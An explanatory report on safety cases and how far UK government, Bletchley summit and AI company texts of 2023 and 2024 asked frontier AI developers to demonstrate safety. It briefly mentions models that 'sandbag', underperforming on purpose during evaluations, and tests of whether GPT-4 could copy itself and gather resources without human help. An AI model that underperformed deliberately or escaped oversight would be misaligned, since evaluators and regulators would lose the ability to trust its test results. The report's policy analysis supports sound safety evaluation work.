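# Safety case language in government and summit documents on frontier AI, 2023 and 2024

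## What a safety case is and how to recognise one in an official text

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, the companies that run nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms have to write one, and so do the people in charge of military aircraft. They write it for a reader who can reject it. For example, an offshore operator cannot lawfully run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

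In 2023 and 2024 governments published their first substantial texts on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A word search isn't enough to tell whether those texts asked developers for safety cases, because officials can ask for a safety case without using the term, or ask for most of its parts without asking anyone to put them together.

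### Claim, evidence and argument

In the usual British wording, a safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given environment". The wording comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's standard for managing the safety of military systems. The ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in force from 8 July 2024, repeats it. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, quoted the same standard when it took up the idea. AISI's own shorter version covers an AI system "within a particular training or deployment context".

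Suppose a company wants to run a pump that moves flammable liquid on an offshore platform. It could claim that this pump, on this platform, at pressures up to a stated limit, will not leak in a way that could start a fire. "The pump is safe" would be too vague to argue for. The evidence might be a pressure test, a maintenance log and calculations of how fast the seals wear. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. A leak could come from the casing, the seals or a mistake during maintenance. The pressure test covers the casing, the crew replaces the seals long before they wear through, and nobody can start the pump while a fitter is working on it. Without the argument, an inspector would have to guess why the evidence is reassuring. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written by the regulator of British military aircraft, takes from the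 safety engineer Tim Kelly the point that an argument without evidence is unfounded, and evidence without an argument is unexplained.

Real safety cases branch into smaller claims, each of which needs its own support. One of the manual's worked examples splits the claim that an aircrew is competent for its task into claims that the crew members are qualified, that they have flown recently enough, and that somebody assesses them periodically. For recent flying, the Authority suggests orders that set a minimum, an annual plan with enough training hours, records showing that enough aircraft are fit to fly, and proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month. The Authority says good evidence includes "verbs as well as nouns", and the monthly checks are needed because a logbook proves nothing if nobody keeps it up to date.

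An argument laid out like this is also easier to refute, which is much of its value. If supervisors stopped checking logbooks in March, the claim about recent flying is no longer supported, and neither is the claim of competence. The writers may also have missed a hazard; the manual's example states the assumption that they have identified all the credible ones. The aircraft's use may change too. A crew that is competent by day may need more training before it flies with night-vision equipment, so the old argument does not carry over. The Authority calls it unrealistic to argue that an aircraft is safe for every kind of operation in every environment.

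AISI also wants developers of advanced AI to look for direct evidence that their system is unsafe, using "countercases" (arguments that the system is not safe) and red teams (groups whose job is to break the safety measures). AISI counts a red team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence only if the team was capable and had good reason to try, and it requires the developer to argue for that as well.

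### How the safety case entered British regulation

Before 1974 British law dealt with workplace safety mostly by prescription. After an accident, the authorities specified a precaution that the industry then had to take. According to the Military Aviation Authority, nuclear power was an early exception, since the licensing regime under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 already required safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 changed the general approach by setting goals and leaving employers to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries took them up to show that they were complying. Nuclear inspectors still work with them, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) is a technical guide to assessing them.

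The offshore industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations to that effect were before Parliament by the end of 1992.

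The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how the regulations work. The operator sends its safety case to the Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, whose offshore division assesses it. When a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, it became unlawful to run an installation without an accepted case. The Executive estimated the industry's costs up to that year at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. It was evaluating its own regime, although it hired researchers at Aberdeen University to survey the industry. In interviews, managers at nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve companies named the Cullen Report as the main influence.

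*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (UK Government, 2015) now require an operator's safety case to contain enough detail to "demonstrate", among other things, that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has assessed how likely and how serious each risk is, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control it.

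The Health and Safety Executive's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance to its inspectors on an earlier version of the rules, defines "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove". Inspectors use professional judgement to decide whether to accept a safety case, based on the information in it, which they do not verify at that stage. Acceptance does not mean that the installation is safe. Inspectors can still find a demonstration deficient if the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. This reflects the British legal standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

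Defence is unusual because the Ministry of Defence both creates the risks and regulates them. It therefore keeps the Military Aviation Authority organisationally separate from the commanders who own the safety cases, so that nobody both prepares a safety case and declares it acceptable.

### Self-driving cars and military AI

By early 2024 British officials were applying the term "safety case" to AI, though not to frontier models. The clearest example is the UK Government's *Automated Vehicles Bill* policy scoping notes, updated on 16 February 2024, which explain how ministers meant to use their new powers. A company seeking government authorisation of a vehicle as self-driving would have to submit a safety case explaining each self-driving feature and how it passed the legal test, which asks whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally with no human monitoring or controlling it. The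 notes describe the safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" and mention its use in the nuclear, oil, gas and rail industries. They give one practical reason for choosing it, which is that the regulator can list what the case must cover and stay flexible about the tests a company uses to gather its evidence.

These cases would have to meet the standard in the UK Government's *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The bill became law on 20 May 2024, the day before AI companies agreed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The requirement for a safety case was not yet law. The government planned to introduce it in later regulations, subject to consultation, which it expected to lay before Parliament in 2025–26.

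The Military Aviation Authority's notice of 8 February 2024, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*, covers machine learning in equipment that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. Where a project could not show compliance because suitable standards did not exist yet, the Authority told it to use the existing Air System Safety Case to explain how the aircraft meets the fundamental principles, and to gather the evidence through rigorous trials. Frontier AI was in roughly the same position, since it also lacked detailed rules.

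Later that year, the Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all defence projects that include AI. It requires project teams to analyse the safety risks specific to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system. Suppliers of models for safety-related applications must show that they have the people, processes and evidence to justify confidence in the safety argument. Where AI replaces an existing technology or a human decision, the team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. The ministry also accepted that some uses would be too hard to assure and ruled out AI for them.

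Safety cases were familiar in at least two parts of the British government, transport and defence, while other officials were writing about frontier AI. This does not show that the people who drafted the frontier AI texts considered safety cases and rejected them. The drafters also had a reason to hesitate that the transport and defence officials did not. A self-driving feature is meant to work on defined roads, at defined speeds and in defined weather conditions, and an aircraft has a role. A general-purpose model has users all over the world doing things its developer never thought of, so the words "given application" and "given environment" do not fit it easily. A developer can partly get round this by arguing about one kind of harm and one way of releasing the model, but this is a narrower claim than "the model is safe".

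### Five elements

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a 2025 paper by Buhl, Hilton and two other AISI researchers, names three things a developer needs to demonstrate that an AI system is safe: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The defence standard's definition goes no further than these three. It leaves open who has to write the case and who can reject it, and offshore regulation gets most of its force from settling those two questions. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published by an international group of experts in May 2024, included both in its description of safety cases for general-purpose AI. The three things and two questions give five elements to look for in an official text.

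1. A claim of safety. It concerns a particular system and is definite enough for somebody to show that it is false.
2. Evidence. Test results are the obvious kind, but AISI also expects mathematical and conceptual arguments for why a method works, and facts about how the company is organised and how people will use the system.
3. An argument linking the claim and the evidence.
4. A burden of proof on the developer. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, compared a safety case to a case in court with the presumption of innocence taken away: the system counts as unsafe until its owner shows otherwise.
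5. Independent review, by somebody who did not write the case and can turn it down. Independence comes in degrees. Under the UK Government's 2015 offshore regulations, the person who audits a platform's management system may be on the operator's payroll, provided that he or she is sufficiently independent of that system. Acceptance of the safety case belongs to the regulator.

A document with only the first three can still be a safety case in the dictionary sense. Buhl and colleagues sketch a mostly internal process in which a writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with criticism or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. They thought safety cases would probably be most useful for such internal decisions at first, and perhaps for outside readers later. Under this process, the developer bears the burden of proof only by choice, and the company decides how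 independent the review is.

### Documents that look like safety cases

Four kinds of document appear regularly in texts on frontier AI, and a developer can produce any of them without arguing that a particular system is safe. Each has a counterpart in the example of the pump on the platform.

A risk assessment is a judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For a pump, it might record that a seal failure is unlikely but could kill people. The assessor can stop there, without anyone claiming that the pump is fit to run. According to the Military Aviation Authority, defence policy does not accept a simple risk assessment for complex systems such as aircraft and ships, because the risks add up and interact. A safety case has to address those risks together.

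An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The result is evidence, and the developer still has to argue from it to a conclusion about safety. Suppose a model does badly on a test of whether it can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. To conclude that releasing it would not add to that danger, the developer has to argue that the test covers the skills the amateur would need, that the testers got the best performance the model was capable of, and that users could not do much better with extra training or tools. Any of these claims could be wrong. Buhl and colleagues list two of these weak points as open problems: whether developers are drawing out a model's full capabilities, and whether future models might "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. AISI nonetheless judged that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for existing models, which lacked the abilities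 needed for risks such as irreversible loss of human control.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and known limitations. A reader may finish even a full and honest model card without learning whether the developer thinks the model is safe enough for a particular use, or why.

The document most easily confused with a safety case is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from all its frontier models. Such policies usually contain risk thresholds, levels of risk set in advance beyond which the company will not develop or deploy a model without further safeguards. A safety framework is like an oil company's standing policy on pressurised equipment, in that someone still has to show that a particular pump complies with it. According to Buhl and colleagues, the framework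 sets conditions for all of a developer's systems, and a safety case can be used to test one system against them.

### Name, substance and ingredients

A safety framework can call for a safety case, and AISI pointed to two that did. Google DeepMind's framework had a level of deployment safeguards called "safety case with red team validation". Anthropic's early sketch of its rules for much more capable models used the phrase "affirmative cases" for roughly the same thing, which a search for "safety case" would have missed.

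Officials may use the term "safety case", as those working on self-driving cars did. They ask for its substance, whatever they call it, when they require a developer to show with reasons and evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe, and to satisfy someone with the power to refuse. The 2015 offshore regulations would still require operators to demonstrate this if the words "safety case" were removed. Officials ask only for ingredients when they call for tests, reports, thresholds or incident plans as separate items, because a developer could deliver all of them without ever arguing that its model is safe.

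The verbs in a text are a fair first guide to whether it describes a safety case. "Assess", "evaluate", "report" and "publish" refer to parts of a safety case, while "demonstrate", "justify" and "show that" come closer to describing a safety case itself. It also helps to check what the developer must demonstrate, since showing that the company has good processes is different from showing that a given model is safe.

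Thresholds are the hardest to classify. A rule may forbid deploying a model if tests show that it is dangerous, or until the developer has shown that it is not. The first rule allows an untested model to be deployed, while the second does not, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Many sentences in official texts on AI can be read either way, so a reader has to look at what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear.

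A document can be called a safety case without containing the argument it needs. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases for military aircraft were too often just collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the documents to the claim. A government that asks for a "safety case" without saying what argument it must contain or who will review it may receive the same kind of document.

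### The official texts by date

The main official texts on frontier AI appeared alongside the British ones on vehicles and defence, in this order:

- 27 October 2023: the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the G7 countries publish a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under their Hiroshima Process.
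- 1 November 2023: governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 8 February 2024: the Military Aviation Authority issues its notice on AI in safety-critical aircraft systems.
- 16 February 2024: the UK Government updates its notes on the Automated Vehicles Bill, with the passage on safety cases.
- 17 May 2024: the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI comes out.
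- 20 May 2024: the Automated Vehicles Act becomes law.
- 21 May 2024: AI companies agree the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.
- August 2024: AISI announces its research on safety cases.
- November 2024: the Ministry of Defence issues its directive on dependable AI.

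## The UK paper on emerging processes for frontier AI safety, October 2023

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit. The paper does not use the words "safety case". It contains 42 practices for AI companies under nine headings, most of them written with verbs such as "evaluate", "monitor" and "share". The department never asked companies to demonstrate that a model was safe, although "demonstrate" is the central verb in the offshore regulations. It came close to asking for a safety case in one passage, on what a company should tell the government before training a new model, where it used the verb "justify".

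### A menu of practices

The department called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge, and said it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". The department had collected the practices from AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Companies already followed some of them, while others were still under discussion. The department warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable, and left each company to judge which ones suited its models. It also wanted the paper to help outsiders read and evaluate companies' safety policies.

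Six of the nine headings came from commitments that leading AI companies had made to the US government in July 2023. They cover testing models (including with red teams), reporting on models and sharing information, security, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated material, and research on the risks of AI. The department thought managing the risks would probably take more than this, so it added headings on preventing misuse and checking training data, and opened the paper with "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as companies build more capable models.

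### Responsible capability scaling, step by step

Under this framework, a company decides what would count as a dangerous model, and how it would respond, before it has one. Suppose a company worries that its next model will help criminals break into computer networks, a kind of risk the department also used as an example. The company starts by assessing the risk, once before it develops the model and again before it deploys it. The department wanted the assessment to draw on tests, evidence from earlier models and outside expertise, and to cover harms that are unlikely but severe. It asked for an assessment before development because a dangerous model that never goes on sale can still do harm if somebody leaks or steals it.

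Next, the company sets its risk thresholds. The department advised companies to tie each threshold to specific test results, clear enough that different people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it. "Significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks" is too vague to test, but a company could set the threshold at breaking into ten of twenty test networks without human help. The department also suggested buffers, which are lower thresholds that trigger action early, such as five networks in this example. It did not expect such tests to detect every risk reliably, and suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and worrying results from open-ended testing.

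Thresholds of this kind partly provide the first element of a safety case, because an outsider could disprove a claim such as "the model breaks into fewer than ten of the twenty networks". But that claim is only about a test, and the company would still have to argue that a model below the threshold is safe to release.

For each threshold, the company commits in advance to specific mitigations and to not going ahead without them. For example, it might decide to limit access to a model that breaks into five networks to security firms whose identity it has checked, and to have staff watch for misuse. Once the measures are in place, the company assesses the residual risk, since the measures may be too weak.

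The department also wanted companies to fit the measures to the stage of release, and to start with small or reversible steps. A company can use a model internally, then sell access to it through its own servers, and only then consider publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it can never take back. These stages are the paper's closest equivalent to the "given environment" in the British definition of a safety case. A model that is safe enough behind the company's controls may not be safe enough once anybody can download it.

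Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety recommends that companies be ready to pause training or cut back customers' access if a model reaches a threshold and the agreed measures are missing. This is the weaker kind of threshold rule because the pause depends on somebody finding the danger, and the developer does not bear the burden of proof. A company that ran no hacking tests would never find that its model had reached a hacking threshold, and so would never have to pause. It would, however, be neglecting the risk assessments that the paper also recommends before development and deployment.

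When a model reaches a threshold, the company would tell the government and say what it proposes to do. It would report again before deployment, once it has put the measures in place and assessed the residual risk. The department also wanted regular updates on how companies assess risk and who is involved. The company's board might sign off the scaling policy, and named people might answer for the main decisions. Outsiders would verify that the company carries out its policy "as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that the company had run every test it promised without judging whether the model was safe.

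The department suggested that a company could adopt criteria for accepting the risk that remains, such as accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase borrowed from British safety law. Inspectors hold offshore operators to this standard, but under the paper a company chooses whether to use it and judges for itself whether it has met it.

The standard would also be hard to apply. An inspector who thinks a platform needs a better fire barrier can point to other platforms that have one, but according to the UK Government press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, issued the same day, nobody had yet established best practice for the safety of frontier AI. The drawbacks of a precaution are hard to measure, too. If the company in the example made its model refuse every question about hacking, the risk would fall, but network defenders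 would lose a useful tool. The company would have to decide how much that loss matters before it could say what was reasonably practicable.

### Justifying a training run

The paper comes closest to a safety case later on, under model reporting and information sharing. The department asked companies to give "relevant government authorities" information about certain frontier models before training, during training and at deployment. Before training, a company should share high-level details of the model and "justify why the training run does not impose unacceptable risk". The July commitment, as quoted in Meta's (2023) reply to the government, was to work towards "information sharing among companies and governments". The paper went further because justifying a training run, unlike sharing information, requires a company to conclude that the run is acceptable and give its reasons.

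The department listed what the company could send:

- a description of the model, its intended uses and its intended users
- the computing power it plans to use, where the computers are and who provides them
- a description of the training data
- evidence from scaling up small models that the full run does not pose unacceptably high risks
- its risk assessments and mitigations, with "an overall safety assessment" of why the run is "sufficiently low-risk to execute"
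- the outside experts and affected groups it has involved, if any
- its plans for testing the model during and after training, and the dangerous capabilities it expects

The items are in no particular order, and the department did not explain how they support one another. For the company worried about hacking, they can be rearranged into most of a safety case:

- Claim: training this model, with no more than the stated computing power, does not create an unacceptable risk that it will help people break into networks.
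- Argument: the model is unlikely to become good enough at hacking to be dangerous. Evidence: the results from small models, the description of the training data, and the company's forecast of dangerous capabilities.
- Argument: if the model does become dangerous, the company will notice before it does harm. Evidence: the plan for testing during and after training.
- Argument: nobody will be able to steal or misuse the model while the company decides what to do. Evidence: the security measures and other mitigations, and the details of where the computers are and who provides them.
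- Conclusion: in the overall safety assessment, the company explains why these arguments together are enough.

The company relies mostly on evidence from small models, because it cannot test the full model before training it. It trains a series of similar models with increasing amounts of computing power and gives each the same test. Suppose that models trained with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned computing power break into none, one and two of the twenty test networks. If the trend holds, the full model will break into about three, which is below the buffer of five. The company can then argue that training is unlikely to produce a model that crosses its threshold.

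The inference could fail in several ways. The full model might improve suddenly instead of following the trend, and the department wrote of "the unpredictability of capabilities advancements" elsewhere in the paper. Further training on hacking problems, or access to tools, might give the finished model abilities that the small models never had. The test networks might also be harder to break into than real ones, in which case a low score would prove little. A good safety case would contain rebuttals, meaning the strongest reasons to doubt the argument and the company's answers to them. The department did not ask for rebuttals in the pre-training list, although it asked companies to describe the limitations of their tests at deployment.

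The paper also lacks an agreed criterion for accepting the risk. Unless somebody defines "unacceptable" and "sufficiently low-risk", each company decides for itself what they mean. The risk thresholds described earlier in the paper could fill this gap, especially since the department suggested that companies consult the government and other outsiders when setting them. But it did not tell companies to justify a training run against those thresholds. As written, the paper would let one company justify a run on the grounds that the model would probably stay below its threshold, and another on the grounds that its rivals were training similar models.

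The largest gap in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* is that no reviewer can refuse a company permission to train a model. The paper defines a relevant authority as a national or intergovernmental body with a mandate "to receive information from frontier AI organisations", and adds that the right institutions might not exist yet. It sets no date by which a company must send its justification, and no waiting period for officials to read it. An official who found the reasoning poor could object, but the company could start training anyway, whereas an offshore operator that went ahead in the same position would be breaking the law.

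The updates during training would still have let officials check the justification after the fact. The department asked companies to report test results at each checkpoint, including any dangerous capabilities that emerged and whether the company had expected them. In the example, if the half-trained model had already broken into six networks, the company would have to report that its forecast of three was wrong. A safety case has to be kept up to date in this way, but the department asked only for new information, not for a statement of whether the justification still held.

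### What changes at deployment

The department said that at deployment, a company should share details of the model, the risks it might pose and the steps taken to reduce them. It did not repeat its request for a justification. This is odd, because the evidence is much better by then. The finished model exists, the company has tested it, and outside evaluators may have tested it too. The department said these evaluators should have enough time, the ability to train the model further, and access to a version without its safety measures, since users might find ways around them. They should also see the smaller models in the same family, which would let them check a forecast like the one in the example.

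| Element | Before training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The training run poses no unacceptable risk | None, although the company describes the risks the model might pose |
| Evidence | Results from small models, risk assessments, plans for testing | Test results, limitations of the tests, capabilities before and after safety measures |
| Argument | An overall safety assessment | "Holistic assessments" of robustness, interpretability and controllability |
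| Burden of proof | On the company, if it chooses to follow the paper | On nobody |
| Independent review | Government receives the justification but cannot refuse it | Outside evaluators may test the model, but nobody can refuse its release |

The "holistic assessments" in the table are the closest thing to an argument at this stage. In them, a company would combine its test results to judge how well the model withstands attacks, how far people can understand its workings, and whether it behaves as intended. A company could rate its model poorly on all three and still release it without contradicting anything it had told the government.

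The paper's section on scaling partly makes up for this for some models. Under it, the government should hear about the residual risk assessment before deployment if a model has reached a risk threshold. But a company that finds the residual risk high can still deploy the model, unless it has adopted a criterion for accepting risk. A model that has not reached any threshold needs no such report, and the company's case for releasing it may be only that it passed the tests.

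The department did not explain why it asked for reasons before training but only for information at deployment. The difference may have arisen because companies were already publishing model cards with new models. The department treated the deployment report largely as a fuller version of these, with a shorter edition for the public. No such custom existed for training runs, so the department had to decide for itself what officials would want to know.

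### The companies' policies

The companies published their own safety policies in the same week, after the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked for them in September. The press release lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and the UK Government's page of links to the policies adds Inflection.

Google DeepMind (2023), Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI (2023) did not use the term "safety case" in their policies. Neither did Meta in its sections on scaling, testing and reporting, where the term would most naturally have come up. This does not mean they rejected the idea, since the companies were answering the minister's request and may not have had the finished paper. Anthropic first sent the government the replies listed in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the paper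 came out.

Google DeepMind described a process, which it was still exploring, that resembled a safety case in some ways. Before training, it would assign a model to a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models, with some margin for error. Each category would have recommended mitigations. Staff would check during training that the model was not far exceeding its expected performance, and afterwards would apply the measures for its category. Anyone who wanted to relax them could submit the model to an expert committee, which would review test results and other evidence. The committee could presumably refuse, leaving the measures in place. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the people who wanted fewer safeguards, although they would only have to argue about the category, and the experts would answer to Google DeepMind.

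Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021, that had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. According to Microsoft, the two companies' teams prepared detailed documents for the board recording how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Because these documents recorded a process, a board member might have had to work out from them why the model was safe enough. OpenAI noted that the board decided whether to deploy a model, not whether to train it. The companies therefore had a review that could stop a model before deployment, where the British department asked for no justification, but none before training, where the department did ask for one.

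OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4 contains a small safety argument. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Early versions failed in preliminary experiments, so the testers concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to do so. The claim is specific and the evidence is relevant, but better prompting or more tools might have changed the result, and the released version might have been stronger than the ones tested. OpenAI's policy did not address either possibility. Its conclusion about weapons was a weaker safety claim. Red teams found that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for someone to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but that it could save hours of research, and nobody had defined how much time saved would be unacceptable.

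Meta pointed to the guides, papers and model cards it had released with its Llama 2 models, which it believed showed how a company could release AI products "with safety in mind". Meta's summary of tests on whether the models could help produce weapons described the findings as marginal and said the company had mitigated them. If Meta had called this collection a safety case, the Military Aviation Authority's complaint about safety cases that are just collections of evidence would apply to it.

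### Criticism of the voluntary approach

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues scored six of the companies against the paper's 42 practices. They gave two points where a company's policy clearly met a practice, one where it perhaps did and none where it failed. Anthropic scored highest with 82% and Meta lowest with 48%. Amazon got 58%, and the other three got between 74% and 75%. No company did particularly well on sharing information with governments, and only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. The group concluded that regulation was needed to make sure companies followed the practices.

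This rapid review treated the 42 practices as things that companies should be doing, a stronger reading than the department's own. Its equal weighting of the practices also obscures the one that matters most for safety cases. Justifying a training run in advance is only part of one practice, so a company that refused ever to do so would lose at most two of the 84 available points, the same number it could earn by researching watermarks.

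The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* in 2023. MIRI judged most of the government's requests to be fine but found independent risk assessments "glaringly missing", and thought none of the companies' policies came close to being adequate. The criticism about risk assessments was fair. The department had asked for outside evaluators, but tests of what a model can do are only one input to a risk assessment. It also invited companies to describe any external risk assessments before training, but did not ask them to commission one.

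The government kept the paper voluntary because it wanted to avoid stifling innovation and thought that any measures should be proportionate to what models could do. It also reasoned that a fixed list would date quickly, since companies and researchers were still working out which practices were useful. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government welcomed voluntary measures because companies could adopt them "at pace and on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology improved.

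Later events partly support this view. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, after many had promised at Seoul to do so. It is hard to know how many would have published one without official encouragement, but no British law required it.

The government's reasons are much stronger against detailed rules than against asking for safety cases. Four months later, officials valued the freedom over tests that safety cases for self-driving cars allowed, and that freedom is most useful when nobody knows yet which tests are best. In its policy, Microsoft had gone further than the government by supporting a licensing system for highly capable models, under which a regulator would oversee licensed companies.

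A better reason for the government to hold back on safety cases was that someone must be able to judge whether they are good. A car regulator can compare a self-driving feature with a careful human driver, but no comparable standard existed for a general-purpose model. Britain also lacked an institution able to judge safety cases. The Prime Minister had announced the AI Safety Institute only the day before the paper came out, and the government described its job as examining and testing new models and sharing what it learned, without mentioning any power to approve them.

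## Bletchley summit documents and other governments' texts, 2023 and 2024

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Participants welcomed the department's paper on emerging processes but did not take up its request that companies justify a training run. The term "safety case" appears in none of the summit's four main documents. The largest group of governments agreed to the least demanding text, and the idea closest to a safety case went into a list of suggestions for later summits.

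### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They came closest to asking for a demonstration of safety when they wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through tests, evaluations and other measures.

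A responsibility to ensure safety is weaker than a burden of proof. A motorist is responsible for driving safely but does not have to convince anybody before each journey, whereas a company that wants authorisation for a self-driving car in Britain will first have to make a case that the car is safe. The governments also encouraged everyone involved to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company that followed this advice would choose who saw its plans, and nobody would have the job of judging them. The governments had different laws and expected their approaches to differ, so they left any firmer demand to national policy.

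On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies met to agree a plan for testing the next generation of models. China was not in the group. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), states that developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where a company would deploy the model.

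The plan therefore covers who tests a model, when, and who is told the results, but not which results should stop a release. Suppose a government's testers find that a new model breaks into twelve of twenty test networks, and its developer had set its risk threshold at ten. The government could warn its allies and use whatever legal powers it already had. The developer's own policy might require it to stop, but it had not promised at Bletchley to stop or to explain why it was going ahead.

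### Suggestions from the discussions

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' notes from the eight roundtables held on the first day. The government published the notes as host and stated that they were not British policy.

The roundtable on the role of scientists, led by Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, concluded that the "burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI". Scientists would "design the tests to demonstrate safety for policymakers". These statements specify a burden of proof, a kind of evidence and an audience, which is more than the declaration does. The group also thought that AI researchers had a lot to learn from safety engineering, the field that developed safety cases.

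The word "remain" is odd, because in November 2023 a company could release a frontier model in Britain without showing anybody that it was safe. The group also left out the argument that leads from test results to a conclusion about safety. No such argument is needed when passing a test is enough to demonstrate safety, as with a pump casing, where engineers know what pressure it has to withstand. No test like that exists for a general-purpose model, so somebody would have to make the argument.

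Another roundtable, on scaling and led by Michelle Donelan, called company policies "just the baseline" and wanted governments to set standards, with benchmarks from trusted outsiders such as the new British and American safety institutes. The roundtable on loss of control, led by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten human existence. It suggested that greater restrictions on some development, or even a pause, might be suitable while research continued. This treats missing evidence as a reason for caution, as a safety case does, but the group did not say what a developer would have to show to have the restrictions lifted.

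The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the boldest suggestion, that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model to be dangerous and keep it off the market until it has been "proven to be safe". Governments could apply this to the current generation of models or only to models above a certain level of capability. Each model would have to pass through "gates" before release, so an untested model could not be released. The proposal resembles Haddon-Cave's court case, except that the model would be presumed dangerous, whereas a defendant is presumed innocent.

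In asking for proof of safety, the proposal went further than British safety law, which asks an offshore operator only to show that it has controlled the risks. Nobody could literally prove that a general-purpose model is safe, and probably nobody could prove it of an oil platform either. A government that adopted the principle would have had to accept a good argument instead and specify who decides whether the argument is good, which the summary does not do.

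Another suggestion on the same list, that governments limit how often a machine may "fail or surprise", might have helped with the standard of proof. Others would have to be able to observe and reproduce the measurements. For example, governments might require that a chatbot give dangerous instructions in no more than one of every 100,000 attempts to trick it. Such a limit suits failures that testers can count. It is less useful for a harm that might happen once and kill thousands of people, where the developer would need a failure rate and also reasons to think the harm won't happen.

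None of this was agreed policy. The summary introduces the principle with "It was suggested that there might be certain circumstances" and does not identify who suggested it or who objected. Participants agreed only to return to it at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

### What the AI Safety Institute would not do

The British government used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which could have become the missing body to judge safety cases. The government's paper to Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes the Institute but does not contain the term "safety case". The Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first tests would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength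 of safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control.

The government had good reasons to want its own tests. Companies were running most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Also, only governments hold the secret knowledge about weapons that some tests require. Testing by the Institute would therefore make the evidence about a model better and more independent.

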